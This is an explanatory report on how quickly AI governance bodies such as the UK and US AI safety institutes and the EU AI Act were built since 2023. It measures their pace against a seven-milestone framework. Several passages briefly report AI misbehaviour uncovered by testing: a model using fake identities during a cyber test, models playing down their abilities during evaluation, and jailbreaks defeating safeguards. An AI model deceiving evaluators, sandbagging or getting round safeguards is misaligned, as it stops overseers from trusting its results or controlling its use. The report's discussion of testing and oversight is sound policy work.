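# How fast AI governance institutions have been built since 2023, and what that shows about achievable pace

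## What is being timed, and why the pace matters

AI governance institutions are the public bodies, laws and international agreements through which governments try to understand advanced AI and limit the harm it does. Hardly any that dealt with the most capable models existed at the start of 2023. Since then, the United Kingdom and the United States have each set up an institute that tests such models, the European Union has brought a general law on AI into force, and governments have held a series of summits and linked their institutes in a network. This report examines how long each of these took to become able to do its job, which bears on whether states could build institutions for coordination quickly enough if AI changed the world within a few years.

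### The coordination argument and the objection to it

One reason for optimism about coordination is that AI might help with it. The argument starts from intent alignment, which Paul Christiano defined on the podcast AXRP in 2021 as an AI system "trying to do what you want it to do". Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. If developers achieve intent alignment, every person, firm and government could have a capable assistant working for them, and these assistants could look for agreements that people don't have time to find.

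Andrew Critch, another AI risk researcher, doubts that this is enough. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he argued that a world of individually aligned systems would be much harder to understand than today's, and that events would move too fast for people to monitor, so people would need algorithms to hold other algorithms to account. People could in principle agree to slow down while they adjusted, but Critch did not believe that current legal norms were developed enough to manage such an economy stably.

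Christiano replied in the essay's comments on the Alignment Forum that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements. He argued that many of the social institutions needed already exist, since firms and governments can use aligned systems as individuals can, and systems that represent people can take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that the legal system might not be up to the challenge. He proposed improving institutions directly, before AI brings these changes, and ranked that among the most important things anyone could do. Critch answered that giving everyone more individual power might simply hasten a destructive outcome unless the systems were also transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users.

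Both want better institutions, but they disagree about whether existing ones, with AI's help, would adapt in time. In 2020, governments had built almost no institutions for advanced AI, so there was little basis for estimating how quickly they could build them.

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, has since made the optimistic case in much more detail in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were easy enough, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal without a regulator. In practice they rarely do, because of transaction costs (the effort of finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing the deal). AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, could cut these costs to almost nothing. In one of Krier's examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a price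 on diesel fumes in their street, and a delivery truck's agent instantly works out whether to pay or take another route. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by economists, also predicts a dramatic fall in transaction costs in digital markets, with results that depend partly on whether agents work inside one platform or across several.

Krier concedes that if the trucking company refuses to pay, a court must be able to make it, although automated escrow and reputation systems could handle smaller sums. He also concedes that the state has to forbid some things outright, because nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen. He accepts, too, that the starting rights over which agents bargain have to come from democratic systems, which are now slow and "ossified", though he thinks agents can improve them. The hardest case he takes up is a government that breaks its own promise,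 since no outside enforcer can hold a sovereign to a contract. He answers that public records and automated auditing would make cheating more politically damaging. That argument has some force inside a democracy, but less between two rival states that each suspect the other of secretly training a dangerous model.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that some agreements fail only because the parties do not trust each other to comply. AI could help verify compliance by monitoring it, or by serving as an arms inspector that never leaks what it sees. A later Forethought essay, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes six coordination technologies that might come soon, including automated negotiation. But institutions would first have to test an AI inspector, persuade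 both sides to accept it, install it in data centres and decide what happens if it finds a breach. The institutions that AI agents would need are also at an early stage. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists the institutions required for well-functioning markets of agents among the open questions for economists, and the newsletter AI Frontiers describes the laws and protocols that would make agents accountable as still in early development.

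The objection is that software may make deals easy to reach within months of its release, while the bodies that check and enforce those deals arrive only as fast as governments can build them. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, considers the possibility that advanced AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, leaving people months for decisions that once took years. At that pace, an institution that takes two years to build would open after twenty years' worth of change. Even small delays could matter because, as Forethought notes, a short lead can decide whether a safeguard arrives before the danger it is meant to address.

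### The institutions

The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop reported that it would keep evaluating models and remain industry's main contact in government. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*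 (2026) reports that President Trump announced "Super Intelligence" as the administration's official term for AI that September.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before either institute existed. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start to apply in stages. The Commission's AI Office, set up in early 2024, supervises general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task. The Act also provides for codes of practice, which are voluntary documents that companies can follow to show that they meet a legal duty. The first code for general-purpose models came out in July 2025. A 2026 amendment, the Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

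Governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, by which time the title no longer included the word "safety". An international network of AI safety institutes grew out of the Seoul meeting and first convened in November 2024. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

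### Testing and access

Much of this activity concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as more capable ones are released, so a model at the frontier when an institute hires its first testers may be well behind it when they finish their first report.

The basic tool is the evaluation, a systematic assessment of how a model behaves and what it can do. In 2023 the UK government set out four areas for its institute to examine:

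- whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon
- its effects on society, such as manipulation or discrimination
- how well its safeguards hold up when testers attack them
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

An evaluation in this sense does not pass or fail a model. The same document states that the institute would not declare any system "safe" or decide on its release, and acknowledges that evaluators can underestimate a model. One argument for having governments do this work is that companies' own tests follow no common standard and outsiders cannot verify them. Another is that tests touching on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

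In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. The timing matters because the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. That becomes harder after release, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, nobody can recall it.

To test an unreleased model, an institute needs the developer's cooperation or a law that requires it. Both national institutes have relied on cooperation, which lasts only as long as the developer wishes. Leading companies had pledged to give the UK Taskforce priority access to their systems, but in November 2023 the UK government could promise only to seek the same access for the new institute. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute's web page, gives it the task of establishing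 "voluntary agreements" with developers.

A voluntary commitment and a binding rule differ in what happens when a company breaks them. In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Six weeks later the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A company that ignores such a pact risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and impose a fine. A code of practice falls between the two, because companies can choose whether to sign it but must meet the underlying duty either way.

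### Seven milestones

An institution has working capacity when it can do the job its founders gave it. Announcements, budgets and staff lists do not show this, though governments like to publicise them and outsiders can date them most easily. This report uses a sequence of seven milestones to distinguish them from working capacity.

| Milestone | Reached when | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Announcement | A government says in public that it will create the institution | Intention; starts the clock |
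| 2. Legal basis | A law establishes the institution or sets out its role | Input |
| 3. Leader, staff and budget | Someone runs it, people work there and it has money to spend | Input |
| 4. First published output | It publishes a test result, a report or guidance | Result |
| 5. Access to what it oversees | Its staff are examining the models or company records in question | Result |
| 6. Power to compel | Companies must cooperate, on pain of a penalty already in force | Input |
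| 7. Survival | It still does its work after a first change of government | Result |

Publication is a weak result because an institute can write a respectable survey of other people's research without having seen an unreleased model. Access is easy to overstate, since a signed agreement is only another input and the fifth rung requires testers at work. How far up an institution has to go depends on its job. A testing institute has working capacity when it examines frontier models and produces findings based on what it examined, but a regulator must also reach the sixth rung. A summit declaration will never reach that rung and doesn't need to. No rung measures whether AI has become safer.

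Institutions do not go through the stages of development in a fixed order. The UK institute opened with a chair, a research team inherited from the Taskforce and an initial investment of £100 million, but it had no statute and had not begun its search for a chief executive. The US institute had been at work for more than two years before a House committee approved a bill to put it into law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Institutions can also move backwards. By November 2026, ABC News reported, the US institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

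Three measures follow from the ladder. Build time is the number of months from the public announcement of an institution or instrument to a stated milestone. Slippage is how long after its official date a milestone is reached. Durability is whether the capacity built survives a change of government, leadership or mandate.

The time it takes to build an institution depends on the milestone chosen, as an invented case shows. A government announces a Model Testing Office in January. By April the office has a director and twenty staff, and in June it publishes a survey of existing research. Ministers have promised tests of unreleased models by December, but the first company gives its testers access only the following June, a slippage of six months. Parliament gives the office power to demand access three years after the announcement. A minister can truthfully say that the office took five months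 to produce its first work, someone who cares mainly about testing that it took seventeen, and a critic that it took thirty-six to gain any power over the companies. If a new government then halves the staff, all three build times stay the same, and whether the remaining ten people still test models is a question of durability.

The starting date also matters. April 2023 is the fairer start for the UK institute, because most of the researchers it already had in post that November had come through the Taskforce. Timing it from November leaves out those seven months and makes it look remarkably quick.

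## Four readings of the record

People who follow these institutions disagree about what their pace shows. Some conclude from the UK institute that a determined government can build technical capacity within a year. Others look at laws and treaties, which take several years, and expect AI to advance faster than they do. Critics of the testing institutes say speed matters less than legal authority, secure access and protection from the next government. A European business campaign argued that the EU had set dates for some of its rules before anyone knew how to comply with them.

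### A government can build technical capacity within a year

Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, made this case while he was still hiring. When he arrived in June 2023, the Taskforce's parent department employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the Taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. Hogarth wrote that, by this measure, state capacity had grown by an order of magnitude. He was answering Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May that nobody in government could get AI right.

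Hogarth called the Taskforce a "start-up inside government". It recruited from companies and research groups such as DeepMind and Redwood Research, and it worked with outside organisations that already knew how to test models. An official moved from the Prime Minister's private office to run the civil service side. The Taskforce still followed the usual Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest rules, which strengthens the argument because other governments could copy the method without rewriting their own rules. The political backing might be harder to copy. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and a cabinet minister, and he wrote that it had taken "a forceful effort" to get so much done in 11 weeks.

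Years of experience are an input, and an experienced team may still have tested nothing. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* offers somewhat better evidence. By May 2024, thirteen months after the government announced the Taskforce, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. It had also released its testing platform, Inspect, to the public and published its first technical post on its model evaluations. Looking back on its first year, the institute wrote that it had started with "no playbook" for what such an institute should be.

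These accounts come from people describing their own work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) give an outside view in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, where they call the institute "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing and with attracting top specialists on lower pay than companies offer. They also say that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Because their assessment covers three years, it is good evidence that the institute became effective but weaker evidence that it did so within its first year.

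### Binding and shared institutions take years, and AI outruns them

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, stated this view most directly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the treelike creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei writes that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. He doesn't blame incompetence for this slowness, and he thinks it is usually for the best that governments don't use their grave powers hastily. But he worries that the actions policymakers are now considering are at least a year behind the technology.

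In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI might not speed up institutions as it speeds up technology, because technological progress does not accelerate everything equally. People still need time to think, learn and talk to one another, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. They ask the reader to imagine that the past century's technology had arrived on time but that everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Decisions would have been worse, because people would have had less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it.

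They also give the real example of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. US regulators held a key meeting on it almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the rules required at least 15 days' public notice. Better science would not have shortened that notice period. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same problem with new institutions and treaties, which governments can spend years negotiating. They see no guarantee that even superintelligence would shorten the process much.

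That challenges the hope, set out by Krier and others, that AI agents will make agreements easier to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse share some of this hope because they think AI diplomats could broker deals between rivals and then forget any secrets they had learned. But some deals have to be made early. The United States and China might agree now that whichever of them develops superintelligence first will share the benefits, because a guaranteed 20 percent of future power is worth more to each than a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign, so an institution built after that point can't secure this kind of deal, however well designed it is.

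The argument is general, so a treaty or joint body that governments had built in a few months would count against it. US state legislatures are already a partial exception. Amodei himself writes that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more transparent, so state lawmakers can act on a narrow subject without waiting for Congress. He also says that a federal AI law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and endorses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

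If institutions can't go faster, the alternative is to slow AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed doing so in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and listed steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily in the meantime.

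Anthropic could take the first step alone, and had outside evaluators at work within about two months. But the other two steps need the kind of shared, binding arrangements that take years to build. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) agrees that AI is already moving too fast for institutions, but says nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. He warns that unless people work out how to enforce it now, policymakers will later turn to a flawed version.

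### What the institutions lack is authority, access and durability

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, doubts that the voluntary first step would achieve much either. Amodei had cited bank supervision as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei's worry was not enough to make him delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. In the longer *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that regulation shapes what a market rewards, and that a handful of unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors would probably produce the worst outcomes.

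On this view, whether a testing institute takes six months or eighteen to set up matters little if companies can refuse it and ministers can ignore it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, has argued this the longest. In May 2024, its *Safety first?* argued that the UK testing institute's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for new statutory powers to replace the voluntary arrangement, and for evaluations of AI in particular settings, carried out with each sector's regulators.

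Two years later, in July 2026, the same organisation published a report that MLex summarised in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The report found that the institute had built world-class technical capacity but still depended on companies' cooperation, and that its findings did not connect to regulatory action. It proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. The comparison with the organisation's earlier view is probably the best evidence for the authority argument, because the institute's technical capacity had improved enormously and the original complaint still applied.

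Writers on the US institute make a similar complaint. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that the institute has the right expertise but lacks money, authority and influence. It had only a peripheral role when the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, and again when it delayed and then approved an OpenAI model. When the government reorganised the institute in 2025, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that lawmakers now had to give it enough resources and authority.

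The American complaint is also about durability. The institute survived its first change of administration, but its name and mission statement changed. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that Representative Jay Obernolte planned a bill to make the institute's work permanent by writing it into law. Until Congress passes such a law, a president can reshape the institute without anyone else's approval.

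Some critics of the US institute doubt that it has the technical side covered. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, calls government capacity still "insufficient" for the most extreme risks and proposes a much larger centre with its own high-security computing facilities and specialised staff. On this view, the United States still has some institutions to build. The Federation has also written that NIST, the institute's parent agency, has no regulatory powers but has a long record of working successfully with private companies. Companies may be more willing to talk to an agency that can't punish them.

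The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that the UK institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body. This is a fair objection to giving the testers the power to punish. It has less force against the Ada Lovelace Institute's later proposal, since a separate regulator could hold that power and leave the testing to the UK institute.

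### The EU set dates for some rules before anyone knew how to apply them

In July 2025, 46 heads of European companies and associations asked the European Commission to suspend much of the AI Act for two years, as reported in heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, Lufthansa and the AI developer Mistral. They called the delay a "two-year clock-stop" (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*), and the campaign became known as "stop the clock". They wanted it to cover both the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply within weeks, and those for high-risk AI systems.

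Their practical argument was about the order in which duties and guidance would arrive. The Act imposes duties in fairly general terms, and companies learn what they must do from technical standards and official guidelines. *European Industry Pushes Back on the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that these documents were still in development, so companies feared they could not comply effectively. Without them, a company has to guess, and may pay for a compliance system that the eventual standard makes obsolete. In a passage of the letter quoted by Silicon Canals, the companies asked the Commission to put "regulatory quality over speed".

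American business had already taken the same position. In June, when Poland was about to propose a delay to other EU governments, Helzer and Torres (2025) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the Act "is not ready". They called its language too broad and its obligations unclear, and argued that the cost of compliance was already hurting small businesses and developers. The Commission at first declined to grant a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Omnibus later postponed the high-risk rules.

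All these companies stood to save money from a delay. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on the EU's competitiveness, did not, but he too called for a pause that September. Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported his call as following repeated demands from business. The speech itself, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), gives the companies only partial support. He wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks", and preferred regulators to judge AI models by the risks they demonstrate in use. But he said that the first rules had taken effect without major complications and that the codes of practice had helped to clarify who was responsible for what. Most of the speech is about how slow the EU is, with no complaint that it moves too fast, and he asked for results "within months, not years".

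Amodei gives a better general argument for waiting, even though he now wants binding rules. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but not how the danger would appear or how best to test for it. A law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the most serious risks. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until they have become hard to manage.

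More than three years passed between the Commission's proposal and the Act's entry into force, so "too fast" is an odd description of the drafting. The complaint makes more sense if it is about dates, since lawmakers fixed when duties would begin without knowing when the standards would be finished. One could equally say that the standards came too slowly.

### Where the readings fit together

Several of these arguments can be true at once because they concern different institutions. A government might assemble a good testing team in a year and still need five years to agree on a treaty. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise the UK institute's effectiveness but warn in the same article that it has no legal power to make companies share models. They point out that in autumn 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute, and that 17 days passed before it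 regained access. Its testers' skill presumably didn't change during that time, but they still depended on companies' willingness to share models.

Amodei likewise believes that legislation takes years and that early legislation can misfire. This is a problem because a legislature that needs several years has to start when it knows least. At the time, he proposed starting with transparency rules that would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, then using what this revealed to design stricter rules. The Tony Blair Institute instead suggests that Parliament pass a narrow law and leave most of the technical detail, such as thresholds and evaluation metrics, to an authority that can revise it.

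That approach might satisfy some people who asked for a pause and some who want stronger powers. A right to inspect a model requires much less foresight than a detailed rulebook for AI in hospitals, so legislators could grant the right early and take longer over the rulebook.

The claim that speed is not the real constraint is harder to reconcile with the claim that law is too slow. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked for statutory powers in May 2024 and was still asking for a regulator that could compel access 26 months later. Perhaps the obstacle was that British ministers did not want to legislate, or perhaps they would have done so eventually and the legal process is slow. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, but they call for different remedies. A crisis might change a minister's mind in a week, but a bill would still have to go through Parliament.

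### The questions on which they part

Seven questions separate the readings, and the institutions built since 2023 provide at least some evidence on each.

1. Can a government build technical capacity quickly? Hogarth counted years of experience. The harder test is when an institute's staff began examining unreleased models and finding things worth knowing.
2. Does that capacity last? If a new administration can redirect an institute or leave it out of important decisions, a short build time is worth less than it seems.
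3. How fast can legislators make binding rules, and do the rules then take effect on time? Amodei expects several years from Congress. The EU has a finished law to time, and a postponement to explain.
4. Does drafting rules with industry save time? Companies know how their systems work and may comply more readily with a text they helped to write. They also have reasons to delay it or weaken it.
5. How fast can states act together? MacAskill and Moorhouse expect years for treaties, but a summit declaration or a joint testing exercise asks much less of the governments involved.
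6. What caused the delays? Slow procedures, unwilling politicians and premature deadlines can all make an institution late, and only the first is strictly a limit on how fast people can build.
7. Is the pace enough? Two people could agree on every build time and still disagree about this, because the answer also depends on how quickly AI changes.

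## Can a government build technical capacity within a year? The UK institute

The UK institute is the main evidence that a government can build technical capacity within a year. By Hogarth's count, his researchers' combined experience rose from 3 to 150 years in 18 weeks. The staff had begun to examine unreleased models by February 2024, ten months after the government announced the Taskforce. However, only one of the four main developers seems to have shared an unreleased model by that spring.

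### From one researcher to a testing team

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, he found one researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That month, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told London Tech Week that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). About two months after its announcement, the Taskforce had £100 million, a chair and a promise of access to models, but almost no researchers who could use the money or the access.

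Hogarth filled the gap quickly. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's September report, he named Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, as research director. He also announced an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, an eminent AI researcher, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Seven weeks later, he reported that the research team's combined experience had tripled and that Jade Leung had joined from OpenAI.

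His deadline was the Bletchley summit, which opened on 1 November. In September he had reminded readers that it was eight weeks away. On the first day his team gave short demonstrations of AI's risks, from misuse to loss of human control. The government then put the Taskforce "on a permanent footing" as the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Nine leading companies agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release.

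Three months later, Hogarth (2024) announced in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, that pre-deployment testing had begun. The institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

The institute published its first results in May, from tests its staff had run in April on models already available to the public. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. They found that some models could supply knowledge with harmful uses, and that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, worked on them. This was a modest first product, since anyone with an account could have tested the same models.

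Inspect, the software the institute released at the same time, has probably mattered more. Testers can use this code library to set a model a task, record what the model does and score the result. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reports that by November 2024 other governments and some of the leading developers were using Inspect, and the institute was adding dozens of ready-made tests. Later institutes can therefore skip some of the work the British team did in its first year.

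### How the government hired them

The Taskforce was part of an existing department, so Hogarth did not have to create a new legal body. The department's top official answered for its spending, and its ministers answered to Parliament. Hogarth could use the department's budget and payroll, and he could go directly to the Prime Minister when something got stuck.

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report, Hogarth called persuading leading researchers to join the government the "hardest challenge" he had faced. Machine learning salaries had risen sharply, and researchers also wanted the prestige and learning that came with working at a leading company. Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce couldn't match that pay but could "compete on mission."

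He also drew on people employed elsewhere. Gal kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped plan the research programme. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society. ARC Evals, one of the outside partners, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. The Taskforce had 11 outside partners by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024.

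By borrowing experts, the Taskforce gained expertise within weeks that it could not have developed itself, but some of those experts soon left. Krueger returned to academia after six months. Hogarth announced Rumman Chowdhury's appointment as a research director in October, but by February she had agreed to collaborate in other ways instead.

The civil service's hiring rules were a further obstacle. Departments must normally fill posts through fair and open competition, but the researchers the institute wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute took this problem to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, which can by law exempt some appointments from open competition. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a trial of "Class Approvals", which let the institute hire a small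 number of people within set limits on the type of role and the selection method. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute reported regularly on whom it had hired.

The Commission later increased the department's allowance for such appointments and offered the same approach to other organisations, which makes it one of the easier parts of the British method to copy. It can't explain the first burst of hiring, though, because the institute only raised the problem in 2024, when Hogarth had already assembled a team with 150 years of combined experience. The appointments can also be short. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), the head of testing whom the institute hired in April 2025 had approval for 24 months.

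The institute has partly addressed the problem of pay by adding a "technical allowance" to civil service salaries. In August 2026 it advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, to manage research, and expected most offers to fall between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure combines a base salary of £74,605 with an allowance of £70,395. An advert for the director's post the same year offered AI Security Institute candidates between £100,000 and £162,500, so a senior specialist can earn nearly as much as the director. Companies still pay more, but the gap would be far wider without the allowance.

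### What years of experience leave out

Counting expertise makes some sense when a government has no experts. Hogarth also deserves credit for publicly choosing a number and reporting it three times. But nobody could tell from this input measure whether the researchers had the right equipment or worked well together.

The low starting point also made the growth look more impressive. The department's total was 3 years in June, so hiring one person with 27 years' experience would have multiplied it tenfold. The total rises even without new hires, because 23 researchers who stay in their jobs for three months add nearly six years to it.

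The weakness is clearest in the figures from the following winter. The total had tripled in the seven weeks to the end of October, but it rose only 12 percent between November and January, from 150 to 168. In roughly those months, the institute began to test unreleased models, which was the work the government had hired everyone to do. Hogarth called the total the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator, and a minister watching only that figure would have thought progress had almost stopped. In his May report, he gave the number of researchers and described what he called the institute's products.

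### What the companies had shared by spring 2024

Hogarth's claims about access to companies' models changed. In September 2023 he wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that his researchers would not be constrained. At the end of October the Taskforce was still working with them "to secure" it. In February he reported that testing had started on models from more than one leading company. But when the AI Security Institute described its work in May, it gave only one example, "a frontier model" that it had tested before deployment.

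The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in the same month, citing press reports, that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute the access it had requested to their latest models. If the fourth had shared a model, Hogarth could still be right that pre-deployment testing was under way, even if the voluntary agreements were weakening as his critics said.

The access that companies did give could also be limited. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that testers usually prompted a model through an interface, without access to its training data. They could see how the model responded to their prompts, but had little way to tell what else it might have learned. A developer might also change the model after the tests. Even small changes can affect a model's behaviour unpredictably, so the results might not hold for the version released to the public.

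On 28 May the Commons science committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" group of researchers but expressed "major concern" that they could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The committee asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before deployment, what it had found and whether the developers had changed anything as a result, according to Computer Weekly. The answers would have been a much better measure of capacity than years of experience.

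It is unclear how much of the delay the companies caused. Eight months passed between Sunak announcing their promise and Hogarth announcing the first tests. For part of that time the Taskforce had too few people to test anything, so faster access in June 2023 might have made little difference. By spring 2024 it had a team ready to work, so the companies' reluctance was the more likely constraint.

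### From one model to more than thirty

Access improved after that. Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Leung, by then its chief technology officer, reported in November 2024 that the staff had evaluated 16 models in the institute's first year. The institute had worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It could now run several tests at once on different families of models, which is closer to what its founders intended than a single test.

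The total passed 30 in December 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Adam Beaumont, who had become director a few months earlier, also described tests for early signs that a model could copy itself, and experiments to detect models that play down their abilities during testing.

These totals include models that were already public, so they overstate the number of tests that came early enough to influence a release. Ilott and Leung also explained that the institute can't publish all its results, because they often contain sensitive material. Secrecy is justified for, say, a route to a biological weapon, but it also means that outsiders can't check part of the institute's record.

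The work on safeguards is stronger evidence because developers acted on it. Beaumont wrote that the institute's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had exposed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. He said the institute's work with developers had led to fixes. A company that improves its product because of a government test has a reason to invite the testers back.

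The institute has also had to keep rebuilding what it built in its first year, because the models have improved quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time in 2025, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. During 2025 the institute tested the first model that could finish tasks that would normally require a person with more than ten years' experience. Tests that challenged 2024 models would therefore be much less informative about 2026 models.

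### Seventeen days without access

In an August 2026 Reuters interview relayed by IT Pro's *Reports*, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called Britain's access to frontier models before release "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it. The arrangement broke down within a month.

Washington had shown in June that it could cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable almost at once. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release. Another speaker said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make them unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. A fortnight after the block, Washington let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South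 China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It later lifted the restrictions.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. The UK institute had not tested it. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, although similar American organisations did get access. In July the institute had found Mythos 5 using fake identities during a cyber test. *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not explain the exclusion or connect it with that finding.

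A more likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarised the report and what followed. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the request the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, and justified the policy partly by saying "they're American companies". Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had written at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access, including abroad, as quickly as possible.

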